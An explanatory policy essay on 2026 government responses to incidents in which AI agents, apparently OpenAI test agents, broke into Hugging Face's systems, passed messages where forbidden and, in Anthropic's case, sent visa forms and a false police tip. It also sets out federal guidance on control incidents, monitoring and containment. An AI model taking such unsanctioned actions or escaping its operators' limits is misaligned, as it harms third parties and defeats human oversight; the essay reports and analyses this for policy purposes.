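In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the breach, and sent the company 16 questions. Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal also asked for a vote on their existing bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. They wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

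The most promising talks involved Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On September 10, people close to the talks thought the senators might introduce a bill within a week. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29.

The senators were building on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress but that never became law. None of the main AI safety bills introduced since July is known to have cleared a committee, though Cruz said in September that the Commerce Committee was working towards a possible session on AI bills.

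After the November elections, members of Congress proposed much stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who tests the models | Conditions for release | Sponsors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff working inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards | Two Democrats and a Republican |
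| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval for each advanced model | A Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | A Democrat |

The SAFE draft fits the 2026 incidents best. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. It would also require companies to test models before using them internally, not just before selling them. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it is still only a discussion draft.

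### Investigations by the states and the European Union

State and European officials could start sooner because they already had laws to enforce. On August 3, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI that it "may have violated" state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 20, and California's did the same on September 30. Dempsey notes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that the California investigation covers "incidents" in the plural, so it may extend well beyond Hugging Face.

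California also adopted two new laws, which LaCasse describes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors a year later. Both bills came from a legislative session that began in 2025, so legislators may have drafted them before the breach. Neither law requires a kill switch, as the vetoed SB 1047 would have.

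The incidents happened just as the European Commission gained its powers over general-purpose AI. Since August 2, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

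In October Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, revealed that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of how far the EU's AI rules reach. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, adds that the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's first three breaches. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

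Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these breaches. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that this guidance is not binding. The inquiry may still be important, because a developer that wants to sell in Europe has a reason to answer questions even if it thinks it could win in court.

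Australia's government pressured OpenAI publicly. OpenAI had waited a month after discovering that an agent had entered the health statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. After the prime minister complained publicly, OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### The White House task force

President Trump opposed new rules at first. On September 14 he called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

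The White House nevertheless became more active over the next month. In late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they promised four layers of controls and audits. On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" where most people would say "artificial intelligence".)

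On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent visa forms to the State Department and a false tip to Philadelphia police. The task force said the same day that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it told Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting incidents, according to Hoefer.

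This is the clearest link in 2026 between averted incidents and a government's demand. Neither the visa forms nor the tip had caused any known harm. But the task force already existed, so the disclosure explains the timing of the demand better than it explains the administration's new interest in AI incidents.

The demand's legal force is doubtful. Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. The task force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, but what would happen to a company that missed the deadline is also unclear. Companies may comply anyway, having seen the export controls on Anthropic in June.

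### The October guidance on control incidents

On October 16, the federal agencies CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published practices for companies that train and test AI agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the agencies particularly had in mind models not yet released and models with reduced safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included both kinds.

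NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines two kinds of event:

- In a **control incident**, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. It counts whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.
- A **control near miss** is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

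The first definition is broad. OpenAI's agents probably caused a control incident when they passed messages to each other in systems where they were not allowed to communicate, although they harmed no one. The false tip would also count, though it involved no hacking. The definition would exclude the jailbreak behind the June export controls, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions has been told to act.

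The term "near miss" is narrower here than in aviation. An aviation investigator might call the false tip a near miss because it did no serious harm, but it does not count as one under the guidance because the model had already crossed a boundary. A control near miss would be if, for example, engineers discovered just before a test that the supposedly isolated environment was connected to the internet.

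The ten practices fall into five stages:

1. **Prepare.** Companies give agents only the access they need, restrict them to approved network addresses and limit communication between them. They build ways to stop agents rapidly and practise using them. They should also assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security mistakes.
2. **Detect.** They watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitoring works.
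3. **Respond.** They preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and shut down unwanted activity.
4. **Recover.** They verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work.
5. **Report.** They coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

Some of the guidance applies closely to what went wrong at OpenAI, where the tests resumed after the service failure on July 4. It would have required staff to verify first that the agents were contained. It would also have required executives to take part in the decision to restart, knowing the risks, according to Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

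The agencies also warn companies not to rely solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read. The agencies recommend outside auditors as well. Critics had complained that OpenAI and Anthropic depended too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR, instead of established security firms.

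NIST had begun this work before the Hugging Face breach. At a NIST workshop on May 14, Raunak and Cihon explained that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked the government to prepare for AI incidents (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people took part and lists helping developers prepare for incidents as one idea for future work. The breaches probably influenced the guidance's focus on training and testing, but the agencies had earlier work to build on.

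The main weakness of the NIST document is that companies can ignore all of it. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The document asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but victims can't enforce this because it is voluntary.

The definitions may prove more useful than the practices. If companies count incidents the same way, the totals could become an indicator, as the FAA's counts of near collisions did in the 1980s. But if reporting is voluntary, a company that reports its incidents more candidly than others would appear to have more dangerous models.

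### What was binding by December

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were already in force when the breaches happened, but neither clearly covers them. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The legal research group LawAI had also doubted that the breach met every requirement of SB 53's deception category.

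New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will soon set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, but they use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. The deadline will apply only to incidents that meet this definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the known incidents clearly does.

GovAI recommends changing the definition so that companies must report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The October guidance already includes the wider scope, so a legislature could enact the guidance's definitions with little new drafting.

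### Why Congress did not act before the election

By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Kingdon expected existing proposals to do best after an event, and this happened with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the kill switch, which was already in draft when the breach became public.

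The supporters of regulation had not agreed on one bill. The original FRONTIER Act would have required developers to publish safety plans, but it lost the support of some Democrats and safety advocates because it would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak, while Republicans wanted the industry to help write the standard. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), no bill seemed to have enough support.

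Several policy entrepreneurs promoted their own remedies. Lieu campaigned for the kill switch, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supported it. OpenAI was also a policy entrepreneur. On September 9, less than two months after its own models had caused the breach, it emailed congressional offices urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". The company may well have been sincere, but legislators had no easy way to tell whether it wanted rules that suited itself.

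The politics stream was the biggest obstacle. Trump opposed new restrictions, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-regulate". Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats and a few sympathetic Republicans could not pass one alone. Johnson also signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that lasted until after the election.

Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by September 16, eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement, the window for Congress to pass AI safety legislation before the election was "essentially shut". Republican Senator John Kennedy still planned to ask the Senate to approve a company-controlled kill switch, using a procedure that a single senator's objection can block. He thought a broader bill could not pass before the election, and probably not in the weeks after it either.

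Democrats won control of Congress in the election and will take over in January 2027, which may create another chance to pass AI legislation. Lieu had already suggested that they set up a special committee on AI if they won the House, and the new majority can build on the three December bills. None of these bills would override stronger state laws, as the provision that divided Democrats in September would have.

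Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. In November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A Democratic majority can put AI incidents on the official agenda fairly easily, but it will need Trump's agreement or many Republican votes to pass a law. A requirement might have a better chance if it is attached to a bill that Congress has to pass, as the one for cockpit recorders was in 2024.

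### Other possible causes

Besides the breaches, the year's AI news included warnings from AI company staff. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. LaCasse cites a Semafor report that his resignation "largely" motivated the Senate talks. Solender also credits warnings by current and former Anthropic and OpenAI staff with reviving older bills.

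Coxon's resignation can't explain the earlier responses, because Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July and the first attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. The resignation explains only the timing of the Senate talks, since Thune and Klobuchar already had a bill to build on. But it is a serious rival explanation for Congress's burst of interest in September, which arose from an insider's prediction, without a new incident.

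The disclosures of spring 2026 are harder to separate from the breaches. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that the heads of the NSA and the CIA had expressed grave concern about AI's hacking abilities since Anthropic announced Mythos. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told the magazine that the Hugging Face breach might not lead to regulation by itself, but that there had now been several "wake-up moments" for US regulators.

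This seems right for the bills, because the June export controls had already shown that the government might want to shut down a model. It is less convincing for the investigations, because the subpoenas, the Hawley inquiry and the European requests all concern particular incidents and would not have taken the same form without them.

According to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), OpenAI also announced in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. The announcement added to the pressure in the autumn, but it came too late to explain what governments did in July and early August.

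Polls could help show whether the breaches changed voters' minds if the same question had been asked before and after July. Hashim and colleagues mention a poll for their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. That poll appeared in December, so it can't show a change, and by then voters had many other reasons to worry about AI.

### Was hype steering regulators to the wrong fixes?

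The law professor Kate Klonick thinks OpenAI's account of the breach misled legislators. She argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) that OpenAI presented its own security failure as evidence of how powerful its models were. Legislators who accept that account will want a kill switch, because they think the problem is an uncontrollable machine. Klonick thinks the real problem was that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and set up its test environment badly.

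Klonick would instead require companies to report incidents, have their tests audited, meet security standards and pay for harm to third parties. The choice of rule matters because a bad one can be very hard to replace. Klonick's example is website cookie notices, which remain although few people find them effective.

The timeline of the breach supports much of this. OpenAI began stopping the tests once it investigated, so it had a way to shut its agents down but had failed to notice what they were doing. A kill switch would not have solved that, though the bill might help if a company knows about a danger and refuses to act.

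However, Klonick wrote on July 29, before METR's investigation and before Anthropic's re-run tests suggested that the models were partly at fault. A good rule would cover both the test environments and the models.

OpenAI also probably did not welcome the incident, and Klonick does not suggest that the company staged it. A guest on a Tech Policy Press podcast argued that no laboratory would want such a breach. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that the incident exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy". The law professor David Hoffman rejects the "rogue AI" story, as Klonick does, but concludes that voluntary self-regulation has failed, according to Cahoon and Sparacino (2026) in *AI Governance*. So people who disagree about how dangerous the models are can still support many of the same rules.

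By December, some of Klonick's proposals had reached Congress. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for harm to third parties, and the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent assessors. Even if hype did steer legislators towards kill switches in July, they were considering other remedies within five months.

Another objection is that new rules could weaken defenders. While Hugging Face was fighting off the attack, it asked a commercial AI model for help, but the model's safeguards hindered the work. The company then successfully used an open Chinese model. An article from CEPA, a policy institute, concludes that governments should not rush into laws that delay the models defenders need. This is a good reason to be careful with licensing and release restrictions, but a weak argument against incident reporting, which delays no model and can warn defenders about an attack.

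The security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that control is possible at all. Berkman Klein Center's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) summarises his view that regulation would have to be global, which seems impossible today, and that policy should turn to defence. He also expects AI companies' money to weaken any national rules. A national reporting rule would miss developers abroad, but most of the 2026 incidents involved American companies, and defenders would benefit from hearing about those.

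### Was existing law enough?

Trump's claim that the government already had enough power over AI companies is partly right, because the attorneys general began investigating OpenAI without an AI law. If they prove that the company broke consumer protection or privacy law, other developers will have a strong reason to isolate their tests better.

Hacking law is less helpful. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so Fischer and Presta think no clearly responsible party can be identified. Privacy law is also of limited use, because most of the reported breaches did not expose personal data.

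These laws also work only after officials learn of an incident, because an attorney general has to know about it to subpoena the records.

The June export controls showed that existing law gives the government much more power to stop a model than to find out about an incident. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as essentially a formal version of the administration's current approach. In enacting that system, Congress would mainly be deciding when the government may use a power it already exercises.
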